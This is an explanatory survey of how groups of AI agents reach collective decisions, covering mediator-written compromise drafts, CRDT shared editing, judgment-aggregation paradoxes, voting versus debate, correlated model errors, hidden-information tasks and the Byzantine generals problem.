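The agents produced only three proposals in 50 events, and the first was the only one in the document until event 38. The workshops proposal was accepted with the support of three of the 20 agents, while the gardens proposal, with 12 supporters, only just passed at 71%. The experiment tests how the rules work when agents hold fixed, assigned attitudes. It provides little evidence about the quality of the resulting policy, or about what would happen if the agents could argue with one another.

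### Gathering behind a compromise draft

Members can also choose between complete drafts. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which each agent has an ideal document, and a status quo text stays in force unless a draft replaces it. The agents form coalitions, each around one draft. An agent moves to a new draft if that draft is closer to the agent's ideal than the status quo is, and if its coalition is at least as large as the agent's current one. The size condition stops agents from returning to smaller coalitions, which helps guarantee that the process ends.

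Elkind and colleagues did not specify where new drafts come from. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) use a mediator to write them. The mediator is a program that picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their drafts, and the members of both coalitions vote on it. In the simplest version, those who approve move to the new draft and the others stay in their coalitions. The process ends when one coalition contains a majority of all agents. Briman and colleagues also drop the size condition, so an agent may join a smaller coalition if it approves of that coalition's draft.

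The paper's smallest example has three agents, A, B and C, and uses numbers to measure how far apart two texts are. B's ideal text is 6 from the status quo and C's is 8, but the two ideals are only 2 apart. The mediator proposes a draft halfway between them, 1 from each. B and C both accept because the draft is closer to their ideals than the status quo is. Two agents out of three are a majority, so the process stops.

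The mediator controls the agenda, which in this example gives it nearly as much power as deciding the result. It is not a coordinator, because it doesn't assign work and nothing changes if nobody approves its text. But the process ended before A had voted on anything. A's ideal is 3 from B's and 9 from the status quo, so if the mediator had started with A and B and found a draft halfway between their ideals, both would have accepted it and C would have been left out. Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator knows every agent's ideal, which gives it even more power. They suggest that each coalition could run its own copy of the mediator to spread this power out.

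The case study applied the process to single sentences of at most 15 words about how to deal with global warming. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote an ideal sentence for each agent. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turned each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings, so that the software could compute the distance between any two sentences.

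To find a compromise, the mediator set a target by averaging the numbers for the two coalitions' sentences, weighted by coalition size. If one coalition had three members and the other had one, the target lay a quarter of the way from the larger coalition's sentence to the smaller's. GPT-3.5 then wrote ten sentences that combined the two, and the mediator proposed the one closest to the target. The researchers ran groups of 10 to 1,000 agents and repeated each setting 50 times.

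| How the mediator found its proposal | Average number of proposals until a majority formed |
|---|---|
| Best of ten combined sentences (three different prompts) | 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5 |
| One combined sentence | 7.5 |
| A random sentence | 41.8 |

Asking for ten candidates and measuring them reduced the number of proposals by about a third compared with asking for one. Briman and colleagues tried a rule called coalition discipline, under which members can leave a coalition only if enough of them approve the new draft. When they combined it with agents that never accepted anything worse than the status quo, some runs passed 10,000 proposals without reaching a majority. When groups did agree, the rule brought the final sentence closer to what its supporters wanted. The final sentence ended up further from its supporters' ideals when the mediator favoured coalitions far from the centre of opinion.

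These results depend on the assumption that an agent prefers whichever sentence has numbers closer to those of its ideal. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in every domain. The assumption seems least safe for rules and contracts, where replacing "may" with "must" barely changes the wording but can change whether a member would sign. The agents also agreed on only one sentence, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a document of several pages, where a member might like half of the draft and reject the rest.

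### Editing the same copy at once

Members can skip proposals and votes and write in the same file. The software then has to combine edits that two members make before either has seen the other's. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a way of storing shared data that makes this possible. Each member edits its own copy and sends its edits to the others. Any two copies that have received the same edits are identical, even if the edits arrived in a different order, so nobody has to decide whose edit came first.

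Suppose two agents share the text "The pool is open." Agent A inserts "heated " before "pool" while agent B inserts " daily" after "open". If the software recorded edits by position, it would record B's edit as inserting " daily" after the sixteenth character. On A's copy, the text is now seven characters longer, and the sixteenth character is the space before "is". A would see "The heated pool  dailyis open." while B would see "The heated pool is open daily."

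A CRDT avoids this by giving every character a permanent identifier, such as the agent's name plus a running number. B's instruction becomes "insert after the character n with this identifier", which points to the same place on both copies. If both agents insert text at the same place, the software compares the identifiers and applies a fixed rule, so the insertions appear in the same order on every copy.

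The fixed rule guarantees that the copies match, but not that the text makes sense. If A adds " until 6" after "open" while B adds " until 8", both copies will read "The pool is open until 6 until 8." The agents have technically reached consensus, since they hold the same text, but neither wrote or approved that sentence.

The technique works for prose as well as code. *CoWriter* (2026) uses Yjs, a CRDT library, to let a person and a language model edit a document together. The largest test with several agents is on code. In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, built small web applications in a shared Yjs document. An "outliner" agent first wrote a skeleton with TODO placeholders, and up to five other agents filled them in. To claim a placeholder, an agent wrote its name beside it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked whether its name was still there.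 If two agents claimed a placeholder at once, the CRDT kept the same name in every copy of the document, and only that agent went ahead.

The outliner divides the work in advance, and a central server relays the edits, so the system is not fully leaderless. But the agents that fill in the placeholders work as peers. They coordinate only by watching the document change, without messaging one another.

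Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times with the agents working in parallel and 50 times with them working one after another, for 600 trials in total.

| Task | Change in time when working in parallel | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe game | −21.1% | −11% |
| Markdown text editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% |
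| Algorithm visualiser | +39.4% | +189% |

Across all the tasks, parallel work was 13.1% slower. The three tasks that slowed down were also the ones in which the agents wrote far more code. Per character, parallel work was faster on every task except the text editor, and Pugachev concludes that the extra code, not poor coordination, caused most of the delay. But the extra code may itself result from poor coordination, if each agent builds its own version of something they could have shared. Pugachev acknowledges that the measurements cannot separate the two.

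Merging never failed in the 600 trials, but the merged programs sometimes contradicted themselves, for instance by declaring the same item twice or by passing text to a function that requires a number. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and put the rate of such conflicts at 5% to 10%. But the same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Those rates cannot average 10% or less, so the inspection doesn't establish how often the contradictions occur.

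Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both wrote and graded the programs, scored those written in parallel 25% higher for how efficiently they ran but 7.7% lower for code quality. Compiler errors per 1,000 characters fell in five of the six tasks, although a final "evaluator" agent had the job of repairing conflicts and may have removed some. Prose has no compiler to flag conflicts, so if two agents write incompatible opening hours on different pages of a handbook, the error may stay until a reader notices it.

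A better merging method cannot remove this problem entirely. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes edits whose order makes no difference from edits whose order matters. A CRDT may be all a group needs for the first kind, such as adding items to a list of sources. No merge can restore a proper sequence for the second kind, such as withdrawing money from a shared budget, where two withdrawals that each fit the budget may together exceed it.

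*S-Bus* (2026) likewise recommends CRDTs where agents only add material, and compares two ways of handling real conflicts. The software can reject an edit when the text it relied on has changed and make the agent try again, or a language model can reconcile the conflicting passages afterwards. That model would need permission to reword what others wrote, which would make it an editor. Agents can also prevent many conflicts by reserving a file before they write in it. In *AgentRoom*, Cho and Lee (2026) found that a single agent had an average quality score of 0.544 on a programming task. Two agents averaged 0.575 with only a shared CRDT, and 0.669 when they could also reserve files and post messages.

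### When majorities contradict one another

A document can contradict itself even if every member reads all of it and votes carefully. Suppose three models are writing a notice about a bridge. They all agree that the bridge should close on Friday if and only if it is unsafe in high winds and high winds are coming. They vote on each statement separately.

| | The bridge is unsafe in high winds | High winds are coming on Friday | The bridge should close on Friday |
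|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each model's own answers are consistent. The notice would warn that the bridge is unsafe in high winds and that high winds are coming, but it would not recommend closing the bridge. A proposal to add "The bridge should stay open on Friday" would also pass by two votes to one.

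The relative majority rule would produce this notice because each model is satisfied with two of the three statements, for a total of 2, while the best consistent notice reaches only 1.67. Finanser and Talmon recognise that their rules can produce inconsistent documents, and suggest that future work explore rules that consider several paragraphs together.

Legal scholars found the problem in courts, where a majority of judges may hold that a contract was valid and a majority that the defendant broke it, while a different majority finds the defendant not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

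- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the procedure treats every statement alike, so two statements with the same supporters get the same result.

No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments will be consistent, cover every statement and include whatever follows from the statements the group accepts.

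The table contains the core of the proof. Call the first two statements P and Q, so that the third is "P and Q". P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters among the models. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept "P and Q" in order to take a position, but "P and Q" implies P, which it has rejected. For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs with opposite views, which keeps the three numbers equal. For even groups, they use a tie over "P and Q".

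The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that replaces anonymity with a much weaker condition, that the group must accept whatever all its members accept. The group must still decide each statement only from the votes on that statement. When the statements have enough logical connections, as they do in the bridge example, the only procedure that meets these conditions and always gives a complete and consistent result is to adopt the views of one fixed member. A group of peers therefore has to give up one of the other conditions.

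The usual choice is to give some statements priority over others. The models could vote only on the two reasons and let the recommendation follow from them. They would then recommend closing the bridge, although two of the three voted against closing it. More generally, the group can vote on statements in a fixed order and let earlier decisions limit later ones. Suppose the models vote first on closing the bridge and decide against it. If they next agree that the bridge is unsafe, they have to deny that high winds are coming. If they vote on the winds second, they have to deny that the bridge is unsafe. Whoever sets the order can therefore pick among three different notices, and members may not agree on which statements are the reasons and which is the conclusion.

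The group can also leave some questions open. With k statements, counting a statement and its negation as one, the group will never contradict itself if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted statement, so even if the group accepts k statements, at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's views are consistent, the document is too. But this threshold is hard to meet. With three statements, it is more than two thirds, so the notice about the bridge would be empty. With 20 statements, it is more than 95%, so any group of 20 or fewer would need unanimity. Smooth rules move towards such thresholds over time, so they should also make contradictions rarer, but the guarantee holds only if every member votes on every statement.

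Discussion can help by changing the members' views so that majority voting gives consistent results. List and Pettit show that an odd-sized group gets consistent results if its members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle member on every statement, and that member's views are consistent. The three models in the bridge example can't be lined up this way, and a group can't count on discussion to make it possible.

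The group can also choose the consistent document that differs least from the members' views overall. In the bridge example, the models' own three notices tie, because each differs from the members' views on four points in total. The group would still need a way to break the tie.

Finally, the members can vote on complete drafts, as in the coalition process, and reject any draft that contradicts itself. Suppose the existing notice denies all three statements. Model 1 disagrees with it on all three points but with Model 2's notice on only two, so it would accept Model 2's notice as an improvement, and those two models would form a majority. It would accept Model 3's notice for the same reason. Both notices are consistent and keep the bridge open, but one says no high winds are coming and the other says the bridge can withstand them. The mediator decides which notice the town reads by choosing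 which draft to propose first.

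## Should peers vote or talk?

Peers who have all seen the same evidence should usually vote without talking first. A vote needs only one answer from each member and keeps those answers independent, while discussion takes more messages and makes the answers more alike. When each member knows something the others do not, they should exchange facts before they vote, because otherwise a fact that only one member holds cannot reach the rest. This section covers decisions on a single answer, such as an exam option or an evacuation site.

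### What a vote can gain

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters choose between two options, all voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they decide independently. For groups with an odd number of voters, the majority's chance of being right then rises with group size and approaches certainty, according to *Bridging Dependence* (2026).

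Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The 10 is the number of ways to pick which three voters are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to pick which four are. Voting raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and eleven such voters would reach 92.2%. Voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 31.7% of the time.

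The size of the majority matters too. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each voter's chance of being right, q is 1 − p, and d is the margin in votes. With p at 0.7, a five-to-nothing vote is right 98.6% of the time, a four-to-one vote 92.7%, and a three-to-two vote 70%, the same as a single voter.

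Exam questions often have more than two options. For such questions, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough group will probably give the right answer the most votes if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. This holds even if each voter's chance of choosing it is 50% or less.

The assumption that fails most often is independence. Suppose that on half of all questions the five voters copy one member's answer, and on the other half they decide separately. The majority's accuracy is then

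0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.768.

Copying half the time removes about half the gain. Adding voters cannot make up for this, because the group is still only 70% accurate whenever it copies, so even an infinitely large group would reach only 85% accuracy overall.

### Models make the same mistakes

Language models can make the same mistakes without copying one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option.

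| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agree on wrong answers more often. On Helm, two models from the same company did so about 2 points more often than other pairs. In the study's regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would do so about 13 points more often. Using models from different companies therefore adds less independence than a designer might hope.

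Some of this overlap may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially plausible, any two models that err will tend to pick it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by estimating how likely the other models in their set of 38 were to pick each wrong answer. Pairs still shared more failures than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large among pairs whose writing differed most in structure. The researchers measured that difference by how much space a compression program saved by storing two models' texts together. A designer could use this measure to choose members, although it predicts shared failure and may not explain it.

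Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of independent voters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. In the copying example ρ is 0.5, so five voters count as 1.67 independent ones. This number measures the group's independent information, but it is a poor guide to the group's accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for converting it to a majority's accuracy, but for the copying example the result is 71% instead of the exact 76.8%.

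Recent models' errors are highly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses on 400 items. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The panel's majority was right 93.3% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98.2% of the time.

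Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but may not make it more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was 91.5% accurate, lower than the three-model panel's. On a second dataset, where models judged which responses were safer, the strong models had less of an advantage, and the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

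Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

When models make such similar errors, a vote may do worse than the group's best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. Arora (2025), in *Consensus Is All You Need*, combined two groups of four models on general-knowledge questions.

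| Test | Models | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Story explanations, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| General knowledge, stronger models (Arora) | 4 | 89.4% | 93.3% |
| General knowledge, weaker models (Arora) | 4 | 77.3% | 84.2% |

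Arora's results are the exception. They are weaker evidence than the others because the study is small and does not report how many questions it used, but they suggest that voting can still work better than talking when the members get different questions wrong. On Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The comparison with the best member is also a little unfair to voting, because finding the best member requires testing the models on questions with known answers, which voting doesn't. On the first of Kohli's datasets, the average member scored 67.5%, so a group that didn't know which member was best would have gained 4.5 points on average by voting instead of picking a member at random.

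For the same reason, unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed on a pair of sentences, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine voters with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

Sometimes no member has the right answer to vote for. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. No vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. The same limit applies to any method that picks one of the members' answers, but a discussion could in principle exceed it if the members work out a new answer.

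### Ways of talking

In the usual form of debate, each agent first answers alone. In each round after that, it reads the others' answers and reasons and then revises its own answer, and the group votes at the end. If every agent reads every other agent's answers, total reading grows with the square of the group's size.

Gossip reduces this overhead. *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) describes it as a scheme where each agent regularly exchanges what it knows with a randomly chosen neighbour. News spreads quickly even though no agent addresses the whole group. If each agent talks to one partner per round, the number that know a fact can double each time, so a fact could reach 1,000 agents in as few as ten rounds. Random meetings take somewhat longer because some agents hear the same news twice. Engineers have long used gossip to keep databases synchronised, but it is less well tested as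 a way for language models to reason. Arora's study has "gossip" in its subtitle, but its models pooled their answers and took a majority vote.

When opinions are numbers, the standard model of discussion is DeGroot averaging. In every round, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much the agent trusts each source.

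Suppose A, B and C estimate that a road repair will take 10, 12 and 16 days. A and B each give half the weight to their own estimate and half to C's. C gives half to its own and a quarter each to A's and B's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| After round 1 | 13 | 14 | 13.5 |
| After round 2 | 13.25 | 13.75 | 13.5 |
| After round 3 | 13.375 | 13.625 | 13.5 |

In round 1, for example, A moves to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13. The gap between A and B halves every round, and all three estimates approach 13.5. That is ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 12 + ½ × 16, so C's first estimate counts twice as much as either of the others, because A and B both take C's estimate into account. The plain mean would have been 12.7. The process doesn't use the repair's actual duration, so if the repair really takes 10 days, A started with the right estimate and moved away from it.

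Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, give the conditions for DeGroot averaging to end in consensus. A chain of listeners must connect every agent to every other, and at least one agent must give some weight to its own opinion. They then tested the theory on groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank at about the speed the theory predicts. But the theory's forecast of whether the group would end up for, neutral or against was right only 32% of the time, no better than a guess, because the model's own leaning on each topic shifted the group's opinion. How well the theory fits also depends on the model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed DeGroot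 averaging closely, while Mistral Large agents fitted it worst.

### Ending a discussion with a vote or with consensus

Agents that discuss a question still need a rule for settling on an answer. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven such rules while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Three agents, each with an expert persona, discussed questions from six datasets. Under the four voting protocols, they talked for three rounds and then chose among the proposed solutions by single votes, rankings, approvals or points. Under the three consensus protocols, they worked on one shared solution until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them accepted it, depending on the protocol. "Consensus" in this paper therefore doesn't always mean full agreement.

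These are the average scores with Llama 3 8B, a small model. They leave out approval voting, which failed to reach a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

| Dataset | Kind of task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning (reading a passage) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
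| StrategyQA | Reasoning (several steps) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus scored 2.8 points higher than voting on knowledge tasks but 13.2 points lower on reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors through repeated checking, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. They recommend choosing the protocol based on the task.

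The recommendation for reasoning is weaker than the average implies. Voting and consensus tied on StrategyQA. Two thirds of the 13.2 points come from MuSR, where the small model often failed to follow its instructions under the consensus protocols. The larger Llama 3 70B followed them, and the big gain disappeared. On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better on questions that the passage answers, while consensus was better at recognising those it doesn't.

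The study also found that accuracy on StrategyQA tended to rise with more agents and fall with more rounds of discussion before the vote. Having each agent write its own answer before reading the others' added 3.3 points. Letting agents see only the previous round's solutions, with no conversation, added 7.4 points. Both changes also made the final answers more varied.

### Does discussion improve on the first vote?

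Choi and colleagues tested whether discussion itself contributes anything. They had five copies of one model answer questions from seven datasets, then compared an immediate majority vote with one taken after several rounds in which each copy read all the others' answers.

| Model | One agent | Vote at once | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
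| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, as earlier papers had reported, but voting immediately without debate did better still and used less compute. For Qwen, the advantage of voting immediately depends heavily on one dataset of arithmetic problems, where the immediate vote scored 99% and the vote after two rounds of debate scored 76%. The two methods tied on the other six datasets. For Llama, the immediate vote still did better when the arithmetic dataset was excluded.

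To explain this, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. It picks its reply at random, using these beliefs as the probabilities. Then it reads its neighbours' replies and adds one to the matching tally for each reply.

Suppose an agent's tallies are 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.7. It reads five replies from agents with the same belief. On average 3.5 of them are right, and its expected new belief is

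(7 + 3.5) ÷ (10 + 5) = 0.7.

The belief will move in any single debate. Five right replies raise it to 0.8, for example, while two right replies lower it to 0.6. But the rises and falls cancel out on average in every round. This makes the belief a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Discussion brings the agents closer to agreement but doesn't improve their accuracy on average.

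Talking can even make the group's vote less accurate. If all five agents in the example start with these tallies and read all five first replies, each is still right 70% of the time after one round. But because they have updated on the same replies, their errors become correlated, as with the copying in the earlier example, and the accuracy of their majority drops from 83.7% to 82.6%. If they start with weaker beliefs, tallies of 0.7 and 0.3, it drops to 78.0%.

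The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. The second is that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. The second matters less, because Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for a mixed group as a whole. Most replies dispute the first assumption.

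Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, accept the proof as a boundary case but argue that real agents can do more than count each other's answers. If agents check the calculations they read, right answers gain more support than wrong ones, and the group can reach the right answer even when only a minority starts with it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained to criticise arguments well brings its own evidence to the debate, which raises average correctness. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the gain comes from giving confident answers more weight, which raises expected correctness if agents report how sure they are and are surer when they are right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes an older proof, by Hu and colleagues, that discussion can beat a vote if at least one reply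 in the pool strongly fits the truth.

These replies are consistent with Choi and colleagues, who say that debate needs some bias towards right answers and tried to supply one. When agents could never abandon a correct answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but a real system cannot use this rule because it requires having the correct answers in advance. A usable version, in which agents leaned towards the previous round's majority, scored about 76.3% after two rounds, which was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than voting immediately.

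Real agents may also be biased towards wrong answers. On the arithmetic problems, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, but the group's vote after three rounds was right only 67% of the time. Neutral mixing could lower the group's accuracy towards that of one agent, but it should not push it so far below. On some problems, agents must have switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

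Debate improves on a vote if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Zhao and colleagues calculate the difference. Suppose a vote gets 70 of 100 questions right, at least one member had the right answer to 20 of the others, and nobody had it for the remaining 10. If discussion corrects 8 of the 20 and 1 of the 10 but spoils 4 of the 70, the net gain is 8 + 1 − 4 = 5 questions. When members all make the same mistakes, there are few questions where the vote is wrong but someone has the right answer, so correlated errors limit debate as well as voting.

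Their experiments suggest that the benefit of debate over voting depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate, much as the neutral theory predicts. Across eight tests with matched computing budgets, the newer Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with a vote among 20 separate answers. Most of that difference comes from 60 questions on moral judgement, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven tests, debate's average gain was 0.8 points.

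Other studies also find little net benefit from debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate among open models beat voting only slightly on average, because many wins and losses cancelled out. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of a model did better when each reviewed its own work alone than when they debated. In the same study, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, changed its answer in only 2% to 6% of cases, compared with 42% to 90% for similar-sized non-reasoning models. On one set of mathematics problems, debate used 22,346 tokens per question, self-review 12,461 and a single agent 1,811.

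These comparisons of voting with debate all used models far smaller than the best now available, although the studies of voting and shared errors include the leading models of 2026. Stronger models may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one, which would favour discussion. But they also seem to share more of their errors, which would leave fewer errors that discussion could correct.

### Facts that only one member holds

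Discussion has least to offer on exam questions, because every agent gets the same information. Psychologists study the opposite case with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each group member has a fact the others lack, and the facts they all have point to the wrong choice. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

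In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, so North Hill looks like the worst option. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these four facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is still an option because it has a driveway as well as trails.

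A vote without discussion is almost useless here. Before talking, agents chose correctly between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model, and the facts they all had led them towards the same mistakes. Adding voters would make the wrong choice more likely, as the jury theorem predicts for voters who are usually wrong.

Discussion helped, but much less than it could have. Across 15 models, accuracy after discussion averaged 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts from the start. The best group, made of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents, scored 67.1%. Stronger reasoning did not reliably improve discussion, since several GPT-5 versions did no better than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini. Human groups have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, people scored 38.5% after discussion and 60.4% when each had all the facts.

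These figures come from deliberately hard tasks. A computer-generated task was included only if agents with partial information failed it at least 80% of the time, so groups should do better when the shared facts are less misleading. The tasks are still a good measure of how much of its knowledge a group fails to use.

The gap arises almost entirely because agents fail to mention facts, rather than because they misunderstand them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent share everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. In ordinary discussion, weaker models tended to endorse an early proposal before the missing facts were shared. Stronger models pointed out information that was new to them and asked for more.

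Most of the obvious remedies did little. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents did worse after 20 rounds of talk than after 15, and telling them to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7%. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 points with three agents and less than 1 point with seven, although the larger sizes were tested on only five tasks each. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%.

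A fixed agenda worked much better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and voted. On the same 18 tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and from 4.3% to 74.3% for the smaller Flash-Lite.

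Full disclosure did better still, but each agent in the evacuation task had only eight short facts to share. An agent that has read a thousand pages of records cannot paste them all into its first message. It has to judge which facts the others lack, and these agents were weakest at making that judgment.

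## Can peers agree when some members are faulty or hostile?

Peers can agree despite faulty or hostile members if those members make up less than a third of the group and everyone else follows a suitable fixed procedure. Computer scientists proved this for ordinary machines around 1980. Groups of language models that try to agree just by exchanging messages often fail, even when every member is honest. Software that discards extreme proposals solves most of the problem when the proposals are numbers, but discarding a bad paragraph is much harder.

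### The Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals camped around an enemy city. They need a common plan but can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. A traitor may do anything, including telling one general to attack and another to retreat. Agents that may behave like these traitors are now called Byzantine. Lamport later recalled that he wanted a nationality that would offend nobody and first chose Albanian, but changed it after a colleague objected.

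A solution needs both validity and liveness. Validity means the agreed result meets the rules, for example that a few traitors cannot impose a bad plan. Liveness means the group reaches a result. Either is easy to achieve alone. A group can avoid breaking any rule by never deciding, or guarantee a result by always retreating, whatever its members report.

If every loyal general had the same list of everyone's views, they could all apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, and reach the same plan. But a traitor can send different views to different generals, which makes it hard to get the lists to match. Lamport and colleagues therefore study one general, the commander, who sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the commander's. Each general then takes a turn as commander to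 send out their own view.

Three generals cannot do this if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander said "retreat". Two situations would produce exactly these messages:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 has to attack.
- The commander is the traitor and gave the lieutenants different orders. Lieutenant 2 is loyal and is telling the truth.

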